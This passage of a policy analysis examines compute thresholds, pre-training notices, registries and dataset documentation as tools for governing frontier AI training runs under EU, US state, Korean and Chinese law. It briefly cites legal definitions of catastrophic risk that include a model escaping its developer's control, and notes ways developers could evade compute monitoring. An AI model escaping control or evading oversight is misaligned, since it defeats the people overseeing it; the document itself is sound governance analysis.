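That proviso became doubtful in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and thinks GPT-5, released later that year, probably used less. But GPT-5 was much more capable. Ho and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one scale, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year, so OpenAI achieved roughly a year's progress, probably with less training compute. By the same paper's conversion, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people about eight times as long as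 those GPT-4.5 could complete.

If those compute estimates are right, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered Grok-3 but neither of the two OpenAI models. But the estimates are uncertain: Epoch AI marks its GPT-4.5 figure as low-precision, and that model would be over the threshold if its true compute were 60% higher. The EU's lower threshold leaves more room for error. GPT-5 would have fallen below it only if it used less than about a sixth of GPT-4.5's estimated compute.

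Reinforcement learning is one way to get such a gain. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1, an early reasoning model, on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28, a difference of nearly a year's progress. Epoch AI normally estimates missing compute figures from benchmark scores, but not for reasoning models, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

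In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. But post-training itself typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, so a regulator would have gained little by counting it. They also expected that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling. Their advice now looks out of date, since developers put far more work into reinforcement learning, and both the EU and California count post-training in some form. But even a complete count gives an operation in post-training the same weight as one in pre-training, although the post-training operation may add much more capability.

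Computation at the time of use is a different difficulty, because it happens after the training run is over. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace about 100 times as much training compute. If so, a model trained on 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both general thresholds, could match the example model on some tasks. They think the exchange can go further for mathematics and coding, with 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer replacing 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute. Such answers are expensive, which matters much more to a company with millions of customers than to somebody who needs a few good answers.

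A developer can also save compute by building on an existing model. Distillation and similar reuse can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, which would let a developer match the example model's capability with 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's reporting threshold but above the EU's. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that model expansion, which means enlarging a trained model instead of starting again, saves 20–76%. The example run would need 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the top of that range. These are all rough estimates, and a developer couldn't necessarily combine the savings.

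### Selecting models for testing

Defenders reply that the threshold was only meant to select models for testing, and that critics judge it by a different standard. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, appeared soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, partly over its compute threshold. In the two-stage system it describes, developers test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for dangerous capabilities, and the authority imposes restrictions only if the results justify them. The developer of a large but harmless model would only have to test it.

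If regulators dropped the compute threshold and relied on capability tests alone, somebody would have to test every new model to learn which ones mattered. Transformer argues that this would waste effort on thousands of models and ruin start-ups. EU law allows exceptions to its threshold. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations may present evidence that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

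This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds burden harmless models. It works less well for dangerous models that the filter misses, since nobody tests them. For those, the article relies on its observation that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is probably a counterexample. The article anticipated this problem because o1 had just appeared. It suggested also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or to generate answers, or including any model expected to perform as well as those above the threshold.

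Researchers writing in 2026 mostly keep the threshold but expect less of it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) says that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, but he still considers thresholds a useful pre-screen. None of the three regimes he compares, in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, attaches any duty to computation at the time of use, and he would add monitoring and controls at that stage. These might limit harm after release, but they would come too late to help an authority choose which training runs to look at.

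*The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, says a training threshold works only if developers need large, monitored clusters to train advanced models and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Efficiency gains could make models below the threshold dangerous, and distributed training, in which many small clusters work on one model, could let developers do without large clusters. The paper suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that distributed training produces. It acknowledges that a competent adversary might defeat the traffic monitoring.

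### Other ways to choose

Most of the proposed alternatives measure something closer to risk, but an authority would learn it later.

| Basis for selection | Can an authority know it before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Misses gains from better methods and from computation at the time of use |
| Developer's revenue or research spending | Yes, from company accounts | Identifies companies, not runs |
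| Cost of the run | Yes, as an estimate | Covers fewer runs of a given size as chips get cheaper |
| Compute threshold for one field, such as biology | Yes, with the type of data | Little evidence on how compute relates to capability; many small developers |
| Benchmark scores | Only as a forecast | Developers can choose or manipulate the tests |
| Effective compute | Only as a forecast | No agreed way to measure it |
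| Number of users | No | Known only after release |

**Revenue and research spending** are easy to establish early. But a company above the threshold would have to report all its runs, or apply a second test to decide which ones to report. A revenue test would also miss a new company that has raised billions from investors but has no product yet, while a spending test would include it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that training compute may still be the best measure of cost, because the others are hard to apply consistently across developers.

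The bill that California's governor vetoed used **the cost of a run** as one of its criteria. It covered new models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, it buys 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP by the second half of 2026. A fixed dollar threshold therefore allows more compute over time, which keeps small developers out of the reporting requirement but also lets larger and larger runs go unreported.

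**Benchmark scores** are closer to what an authority wants to know, but before training there is no model to test. During training, small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result, and a company that wants to stay below the threshold can pick tests on which its model does badly. An early draft of the vetoed bill tried to avoid the timing problem by covering any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform like one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have covered efficient models, but a developer would have had to predict its model's performance to know whether the law applied.

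**Effective compute** is training compute adjusted for better methods. If the example developer's methods are six times as efficient as those of a chosen reference model, its 3.46 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute equals about 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Heim and Koessler think companies can use effective compute internally to decide when to run tests. They advise regulators against using it, because the factor of six depends on the chosen measure of performance and on information that outsiders lack.

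### Revising the threshold

If compute remains the filter, somebody has to keep the threshold up to date, and it isn't obvious whether it should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler say that efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, so that it keeps matching the same level of capability. But the same gains, together with cheaper chips, bring more and more small developers over any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Tests showing that models just above the threshold are harmless can also justify raising it. Heim and Koessler suggest a review at least every couple of months.

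*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that the 10^26 threshold will rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using capability tests to recalibrate the threshold, but argues against using them as the trigger because they cannot cover every risk.

The threshold could also move automatically. For example, Heim and Koessler describe setting it at a tenth of the largest run to date. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, was the largest model with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list, and in Epoch AI's median scenario the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year. On that trend, the threshold would be about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2026 and close to 10^27 a year later. The example run would have to be reported under the first threshold but not the second.

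A threshold that rises with the largest training run keeps the work manageable. In Epoch AI's median scenario, developers release only 11 notable models in 2030 that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, compared with a running total of 235 above 10^26. The drawback is that, about 18 months after a record run, another run of the same size would go unreported, even though better methods would by then make the resulting model more capable. An authority could partly avoid this with two thresholds, a fixed one at which developers file a short notice and a rising one at which they must also test for dangerous capabilities. This fits Heim and Koessler's view that stricter duties call for higher thresholds, and a short notice takes little work even if several hundred models need one.

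## Notifying and registering a training run

A compute threshold determines only whether a developer must file with an authority. How much warning the authority gets depends on what the filing contains and when it arrives, and the laws now in force differ widely on both.

### Filling in a notice

Belfield lists eight things a company could report before a training run. The table shows them for the example run, with invented details. In this example, pre-training starts on 1 March 2027 and post-training uses half the chips at 20% utilization, which brings total compute to 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

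| Item | Entry for the example run | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Pre-training 1 March to 8 June 2027, post-training until 7 August | Reserve testers for August; help protect the site from March |
| Compute | 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP, including 3.5 × 10^26 in pre-training | See which legal thresholds the run will cross |
| Pre-training data | 57.6 trillion tokens, 0.1% of them biological sequences; checks for poisoned documents | Decide whether to look for testers who know biology |
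| Expected capability | About a year ahead of the developer's last model; may reach its alert threshold for cyberattacks | Warn defenders in that field; compare the forecast with later results |
| Monitoring during training | Tests of unfinished copies on days 25, 50 and 75 | Ask for those results on those days |
| Computing cluster | One site, owned by the developer; peak of 10^20 FLOP/s; 150 MW from gas turbines and the grid | Check the run against power and satellite evidence |
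| Security | Level 3 on a five-level scale; details for the government only | Judge the risk of theft and offer help |
| Testers | Twelve of the developer's staff and two outside bodies, with two weeks from 8 August | Judge whether the tests can be thorough; check later that they took place |

Poisoned documents are documents planted in the training data to corrupt the model. The security scale comes from RAND, a research organisation, and the scale's top level is difficult for any AI company to reach. The entry on data should give amounts as well as percentages, since 0.1% of this dataset is still about 58 billion tokens.

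An official can check several entries against one another. At its peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, the cluster could do at most 8.64 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so the figure for pre-training implies a plausible 40% utilization. Dividing the same figure by six times the number of tokens gives 1 trillion active parameters, so the official can estimate the model's size, which the notice doesn't state. If the developer had entered 60 days instead of 100, the implied utilization would be 67%, which is high for such a large cluster. The official could then ask whether the run will last longer than stated or use chips at another site.

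Expected capability is harder to check against the other figures, but a developer that plans to use ten times the compute of its last model and forecasts no improvement should be able to explain why. A consistent notice can still be false, because anyone who knows the two compute formulas can invent figures that agree. The authority therefore also needs independent evidence, such as a cloud provider's records or the site's electricity use.

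None of the eight items on the list gives the date when staff first use the model. In the schedule used earlier for this run, that happens on day 160, just as post-training ends and before the outside testers have started. An authority concerned about internal deployment should ask for this date as well.

Belfield would have companies publish only part of the information about their security. A company could announce that its security is good enough to meet its commitments and tell only its government which RAND level it has reached. He is less worried about publishing a cluster's location, because its power supply is often visible in satellite images and because he expects a 1 GW site to be economical only for frontier training, which would make its purpose obvious. The second reason has become weaker as companies use more compute to answer users' questions.

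### What the laws require

The three American state laws in the next table share a template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to adopt it, after California and New York. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of their duties apply to "large" developers (annual revenue above $500 million). South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses a compute threshold, but China's Interim Measures for generative AI services do not.

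| Law | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline | Secrecy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notification | Model has used or will use more than 10^25 FLOP | Compute estimate and method | European Commission | Two weeks after the developer knows | Commission publishes a list of models but protects trade secrets | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: documentation, and Code of Practice | General-purpose model; the code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk | Technical documentation; under the code, a safety framework and a report on each model | European Commission | Documentation on request; model report by release | Largely confidential | Documentation is a duty; the code is voluntary |
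| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need $500 million revenue | Transparency report; summaries of risk from internal use | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Report by deployment; summaries every three months or on another schedule | Redactions in the report; summaries exempt from public-records requests | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California, plus a statement about the company | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Statement before developing a model; the rest as in California | Publishes developers' names but not their contacts | Begins 1 January 2027 |
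| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | The public; the state's emergency agency and attorney general | As in New York; audits yearly | As in New York; full audit reports exempt from public requests | Signed; statement due from January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP and further criteria set by decree | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Ministry of Science and ICT | Not tied to the start of training | No public list of runs | In force, with a grace period for fines |
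| China Interim Measures | Public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration of China | Around public launch | Publishes the names of services | In force since 2023 |

Of these, only the EU notification can give an authority advance notice of a particular run. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Because companies allocate compute in advance, they should estimate the total before pre-training begins, according to the Commission's non-binding guidelines. If the example developer settles its plans 60 days before training starts, it must notify the Commission at least 46 days before the start. If it makes the estimate just before training starts, the notice can arrive as late as day 14, when the run has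 already used 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold doesn't have to notify, but the Commission expects it to keep tracking its compute throughout the model's life. This matters when a developer adds more reinforcement learning than it planned.

The notice can be very short. It must state the compute estimate to two significant figures, here 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and explain how the developer reached it. This covers one of Belfield's eight items. A developer that wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk has to give much more. It should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the architecture, the number of parameters, the treatment of the data and the tools the model is expected to use. The Commission may therefore learn most, at this stage, about models whose developers argue that they pose no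 systemic risk.

The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers such arguments. The developer also cannot rely on planned safeguards, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. If the Commission accepts the arguments and the facts later change substantially, the developer has to notify the Commission again.

The other European documents come later. Companies that sign the Code of Practice confirm a safety framework within four weeks of notifying, and normally give the Commission a report on the model by the time they release it. Developers must keep technical documentation for every general-purpose model on the market, but the Commission sees it only on request. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. Since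 then the Commission has been able to fine a developer that fails to notify it or gives misleading answers to a formal request for information. Models already on the market in August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but not to publish developers' notices. It sets no deadline for adding a model to the list, so a model's absence does not prove that its developer failed to notify. The duty to notify applies to companies that place models on the EU market, so a developer that trains a model only for its own staff could argue that it has nothing to report.

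### Company registration and internal use in the American states

New York comes closest to requiring registration before training. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact, and the developer renews it every two years or when something material changes. Officials can use it to find whom to call if they hear a rumour about a dangerous model, but they can't learn from it that a training run exists.

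The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. At the 2024 prices used earlier, the example run costs about $2.4 million a day, so the penalty would add less than 0.05% to its cost. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to send a required document. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York exempts universities and covers only models with a link to the state, whereas California's legislators meant their law to apply outside California too.

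The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, copies the disclosure statement and makes it annual. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the independent audit as the significant step beyond the other two states. In the engrossed text, auditors may see the developer's unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditors' report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditors check whether the company has kept to the law and its own safety framework. They do not have to test the model, and the whole period between a model's training and its release could easily fall between two annual audits.

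The states' most useful provision for early warning requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The law describes three ways this could happen: a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's control.

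These summaries can reach the state before the public gets the model, but nothing requires them to arrive before staff start using it. In the example schedule, internal use begins on day 160 and public release is on day 220. With a summary due every 90 days, the first one after internal use begins could arrive anywhere from day 160 to day 250. If the timing is random, it has a one-in-three chance of arriving after public release. AGORA's copy of SB 53 also lets a California developer choose another "reasonable" schedule, and the developer only has to inform the state, whereas in New York the office must agree to the change.

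The transparency report has a firmer deadline, because a developer must publish it by the time it deploys a model. Deployment includes giving the model to selected customers, but not to outside testers, so the example developer would have to publish by day 190. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved, but a smaller company with a frontier model need only give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses.

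SB 53's main purpose was to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The report describes this as a first step and recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The review of the law's definitions, due by January 2027, could also lead to earlier notice. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell, before they begin training, that the law will cover them. Developers who knew this could give notice earlier.

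### South Korea and China

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems above its compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. An authority could learn more from these results than from a compute figure alone. But developers report on their risk work and do not have to announce that training is about to start, so the results offer less certainty about timing than the EU notice.

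China's system has a different purpose. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must assess its security and file its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials look at the sources of training data and at how the model answers sensitive questions, including political ones. The public lists of filings contain hundreds of services, including some small models and products built on another company's model. The rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A company could therefore train a very large model and use it internally without filing.

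### The American federal duty and its end

The United States briefly required developers to report several of Belfield's items in advance. Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers of models above the compute thresholds had to report planned and current training, how they protected it, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

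The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. It would also have covered fast-networked clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations a second. The example cluster has a peak of exactly 10^20, so one more chip would have brought it under the rule. After each notification, the Bureau would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days.

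This rule would have given more lead time than any in the table. For a run starting on 1 March 2027, the six-month window opens on 1 September 2026. If the developer had made its plans by then, the run would have appeared in its report for the third quarter of 2026, several months before training began. Officials would also have received security information, which the EU notice does not require. In a passage Belfield quotes, the Bureau explained that "hostile actors" might disable or manipulate models the government wanted to rely on. It was thinking about military dependence on AI as well as danger to the public.

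The proposal never became a final rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The government had not published the companies' answers, so there is no public record for judging whether they gave officials useful warning. State laws and the EU's regulation are harder to undo than a duty that rests on one president's order.

Federal policy since then has relied on voluntary cooperation, including an executive order of June 2026 under which developers can give the government early access to models. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would make such reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model or a substantially modified version before releasing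 it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

If the example developer submits the finished model on day 160, a 30-day review ends on day 190, the day selected customers are due to receive it. An extension would take the review to day 220. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from an agency that never answers, but an agency without enough testers would lose its chance to object. Because the review is timed to release, officials would learn nothing new from it during the hundred days of pre-training.

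Other bills focus on what happens after a developer finds a risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026. The Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The law firm describes no duty to give notice before training, so the Secretary might not learn of a dangerous run in time to use that power.

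None of these bills is law, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for legislation on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of that legislation uncertain.

### From single notices to a registry

A registry collects the notices filed for individual training runs, so that an authority can follow a model from its planned training through its later versions. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers register large models with the government and confidentially disclose how they had trained them and what the models could do. The paper treated this information as a foundation for regulation, since a government has trouble writing sensible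 rules for models it knows nothing about.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a registry design based on registries in other high-impact industries. An entry would include the model's architecture and size, the compute and data used in training, and evaluation results. To make developers register, the proposal would rely mainly on court orders and on a rule that other companies may use only registered models.

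That rule should work well for a model on sale, because a bank or hospital can check the registry before it signs a contract. It does little about a model used only internally, which has no outside customers. During training, the cloud provider is the company best placed to check. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring both developers and cloud providers to report training compute, which would let an authority notice when a provider reports a large run and no developer does. They also discuss an international registry of AI chips, which could help with developers that own their data centres.

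The EU lists models with systemic risk, New York and Illinois will list developers, and China lists public services, but none of these lists is a register of training runs in progress. Such a register would need an identifier for each run and a record of any cancellation or change to the planned compute. It should also link each model to the models it was used to build. For instance, the example developer might distill its large model into a student model that falls below California's threshold. If testers later found a dangerous ability in the large model, officials would know from the link to check the student for it too.

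Registration need not involve permission. A pure registry only requires the developer to report a training run, while a licensing authority can refuse to allow it. New York's law falls between the two. A large developer may not develop a frontier model there without a disclosure statement, but the act gives the office no grounds to reject a complete statement because the model looks dangerous.

### Secrecy, leaks, burden and unread filings

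Companies object mainly that notices expose commercial secrets. The state laws let developers redact what they publish, provided they describe the character of each redaction, justify it and keep the full text for five years. Belfield adds that giving such information to a government or the public should not raise the competition-law concerns that private exchanges between rivals might. Drafting may weaken the protection in New York, where the exemption from public-records requests covers internal-use assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries of them is in section 1422. The mismatch is probably a slip, perhaps from adapting California's text, and another provision requires the office to protect the summaries. Still, a company could reasonably ask the office to settle the point before filing.

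If a central file showed where every large run takes place and how each company guards it, a leak could help a spy or saboteur. Sastry and colleagues count the loss of strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing compute. An authority can reduce the danger by collecting less. It needs dates and compute in the registry, but its experts could read the security plans at the company's offices and take nothing away. Illinois's engrossed text allows developers to impose such conditions on auditors, including on-site review and limits on taking notes. However, officials without a copy will find it harder to compare companies or return to a detail later.

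A short notice seems to place little burden on developers. Belfield expects the paperwork to cost a small fraction of the run. For the example run, one employee working on the notice for a month would cost perhaps $20,000, against about $240 million for computing. Duplication is a stronger objection, because a company that sells a frontier model in Europe and operates in all three states has to deal with four authorities, with different forms and dates. The state laws partly address this by allowing federal rules to replace their own incident reports, but no such arrangement covers notices about training.

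Officials may also fail to read the filings, which would then give a false impression that somebody was watching. For now, two analysts could check them all. Epoch AI's median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and even if developers filed all 30 notices in one year, two analysts could spend ten working days on each. New York and Illinois could pay for those analysts because they can charge developers for the cost of running the states' systems.

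An office that is able to review reports also needs a duty to do so. California, New York and Illinois all require officials to review reports of critical safety incidents, which arrive after something has gone wrong. Their laws don't require officials to review the summaries of risk from internal use, which could give warning beforehand. New York's office may pass a summary to other government bodies, while the clause in California's law on forwarding reports mentions only incident reports and those from employees. New York could improve on this without a new law. As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, the new office can make its own rules, and the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. The office could commit to reading each summary within a fixed time and consider asking developers for the start date and expected compute of their next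 run.

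## Reading dataset documentation for signs of capability

A notice may contain only a line or two about the training data, but developers also describe the data in longer documents. Legislators designed these documents mainly for copyright owners and people worried about their privacy, so only a few fields help a reader looking for signs of capability.

### The forms and their useful fields

Dataset documentation records where a dataset came from, what it contains and what its makers did to it. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues first circulated in 2018, set the pattern. It proposed giving each dataset a datasheet like those for electronic components, which list a component's characteristics and recommended uses. The makers would answer questions about why they created the dataset, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, and what people should use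 it for. This suits a single collection made by one team, but a frontier developer mixes a great many collections, and the forms now in use require far less detail about each.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish. Developers tick a size band for each kind of data, which for text is under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Developers must also describe the content in general terms, name the large public datasets, list the internet domains that supplied the most material, and name the models that generated any synthetic data. For data licensed from rights holders, they only have to confirm that licensing agreements exist and tick the kind of data.

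The EU's Model Documentation Form, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, has entries for the model's architecture, the stages of training, the subject areas of the data and the methods the developer used to select and clean the data. A California law, *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), lists twelve items for a "high-level summary" on the developer's website.

| Form | Fields that can hint at a capability | Fields that mainly serve copyright, privacy or fairness | Who sees it, and when |
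|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Types of content; "other" kinds of data; large public datasets; main internet domains; models used to make synthetic data | Licences; respect for opt-outs; use of customers' data; removal of illegal content | The public, by the time the model goes on the EU market |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Subject areas; amount of data; selection and cleaning; stages of training | Checks for bias and for unsuitable sources | Authorities on request; companies building on the model see part of it |
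| California AB 2013 | Sources; types and number of data points; how the data serve the system's purpose; cleaning; synthetic data | Copyright and patents; purchases and licences; personal and consumer information | The public, before Californians can use the system |

The "other" data field and the list of domains in the EU summary are more useful than they look. A developer that treats DNA or protein sequences as a separate kind of data has to enter them under "other", with an approximate size. If it treats them as text, they are counted in the size band for text and not shown separately. The list of domains covers the top 10% by amount of material, which is a very long list for a big crawl. An official can search it for sites known to host laboratory protocols or exploit code (programs that take advantage of security flaws). A match shows that the site supplied some material, but not how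 much or which pages.

The California law has a gap in security, one of the fields that matter most. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity". A specialised model that finds flaws in software might qualify, although the same skill would help an attacker. The law also covers only systems for public use, not models that a company keeps for its own staff.

### What happens when developers leave data out

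Much of the evidence that particular data produce particular capabilities comes from experiments that removed the data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of a pre-training dataset, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. According to the summary in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the filtered models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Safeguards added by fine-tuning a finished model tend to be more fragile.

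That retraining took about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the architecture formula, which the cluster in the example run could do in a third of a second. The experiment is therefore reassuring about someone with a small budget who obtains the weights, but it doesn't show what a well-funded group could restore.

Anthropic found a weaker effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). It used a classifier, a program that scores each document, to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and pre-trained models without that text. On questions about such weapons, the models' advantage over random guessing fell by about a third, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks. The remaining advantage may have come from text the classifier missed or from general science. A developer could write "we removed weapons data" on a form in either case.

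Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners trained in 2025 on DNA from across the living world, is an example of a specialised model with a deliberate gap in its training data. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the model did poorly on those viruses. But they also published the weights, and Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, recovered some of the missing predictive ability by fine-tuning a version of Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The dataset documentation for an open-weight model therefore describes only the model as released.

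The largest effect comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents reduced medical ability just as much and harmed other abilities less. Across a hundredfold range of model sizes, filtering worked better on larger models. For the largest, it caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning the filtered model did about as well there as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. If the same factor held for the example run's 3.46 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, the model would perform like a 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP run in the filtered field and at full strength elsewhere. Nobody has shown that it would hold at that scale, but the result shows that an official who relied on a compute total could greatly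 overestimate a model's ability in one field.

All four cases support the inference that a model that has seen very little of a field is likely to be weak in it, at least until somebody trains it further or gives it outside help. They are much weaker evidence that a model trained on dangerous material has a dangerous capability. If removing virology papers makes a model worse at virology, the papers contributed something, but a model trained on them may still be unable to help anyone carry out an attack. The experiments mostly measured knowledge and prediction, while a long practical task also takes planning and the ability to recover from mistakes, which a model can learn from any field. Documentation that lists dangerous material is therefore a reason to test the model, but the test has to establish whether it has the capability.

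### How to read the documentation

Most of the useful information is in the comparison with the developer's last model. A reader with access to the fuller documentation could work through it in this order:

1. **Convert shares into amounts,** for this model and the last one.
2. **Look for four kinds of material:** biological sequences, exploit code, laboratory protocols, and reinforcement-learning environments concentrated in one field.
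3. **Compare growth.** If the whole dataset has tripled, a category that has also tripled has only kept pace. A category that has grown thirtyfold reflects a decision.
4. **Ask what changed and why.** This includes filters that the developer has dropped or loosened, since they add material without adding a source.
5. **Check every claim of removal.** Find out what the filter was looking for, how much it missed and whether a later training stage put the material back.
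6. **Write down which fields to test,** and pass the list to whoever books the testers.

Each reinforcement-learning environment in step 2 is a set of tasks, with the tools to attempt them and a program that scores the attempts. One might consist of a simulated office network with hidden flaws and a scorer that checks whether the model broke in. The developer collects no text in advance because the model generates its own by practising. But thousands of hours of this practice shape a model as surely as training on textbooks does, so the documentation should cover the environments too. It should give their field, the number of different tasks, what earns a reward, and the share of post-training compute spent on them.

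Step 5 matters because "safety filtering" can mean several things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a section on filtering pre-training data for safety, but the filters it describes removed duplicates, personal information and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. The developer left filters for individual harms to the future. A reader who read only the heading might wrongly conclude that the model was not trained on any material about weapons.

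A filter's success rate also needs converting into the amount of text it missed, because the percentage alone doesn't show how much the model could have learned. Suppose that 0.01% of the example run's 57.6 trillion tokens concern biological threats, and that a filter catches 95% of them. That leaves 288 million tokens. *Deep Ignorance* reports that training on about that many tokens failed to restore the knowledge in much smaller models, but a larger model may learn more from the same text. However, Rathi and Radford found that filtering can tolerate labelling errors if the model has enough pre-training compute.

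### Two runs with the same compute

Suppose two developers each do a training run the size of the example run, with 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training. Their previous models were trained on 20 trillion tokens with the same mix of data. All the figures are invented.

| | Each developer's last model | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 57.6 trillion | 57.6 trillion |
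| Exploit code and reports of security flaws | 2 billion (0.01%) | 28.8 billion (0.05%) | 5.8 billion (0.01%) |
| Biological sequences | 20 billion (0.1%) | 57.6 billion (0.1%) | 1.15 trillion (2%) |
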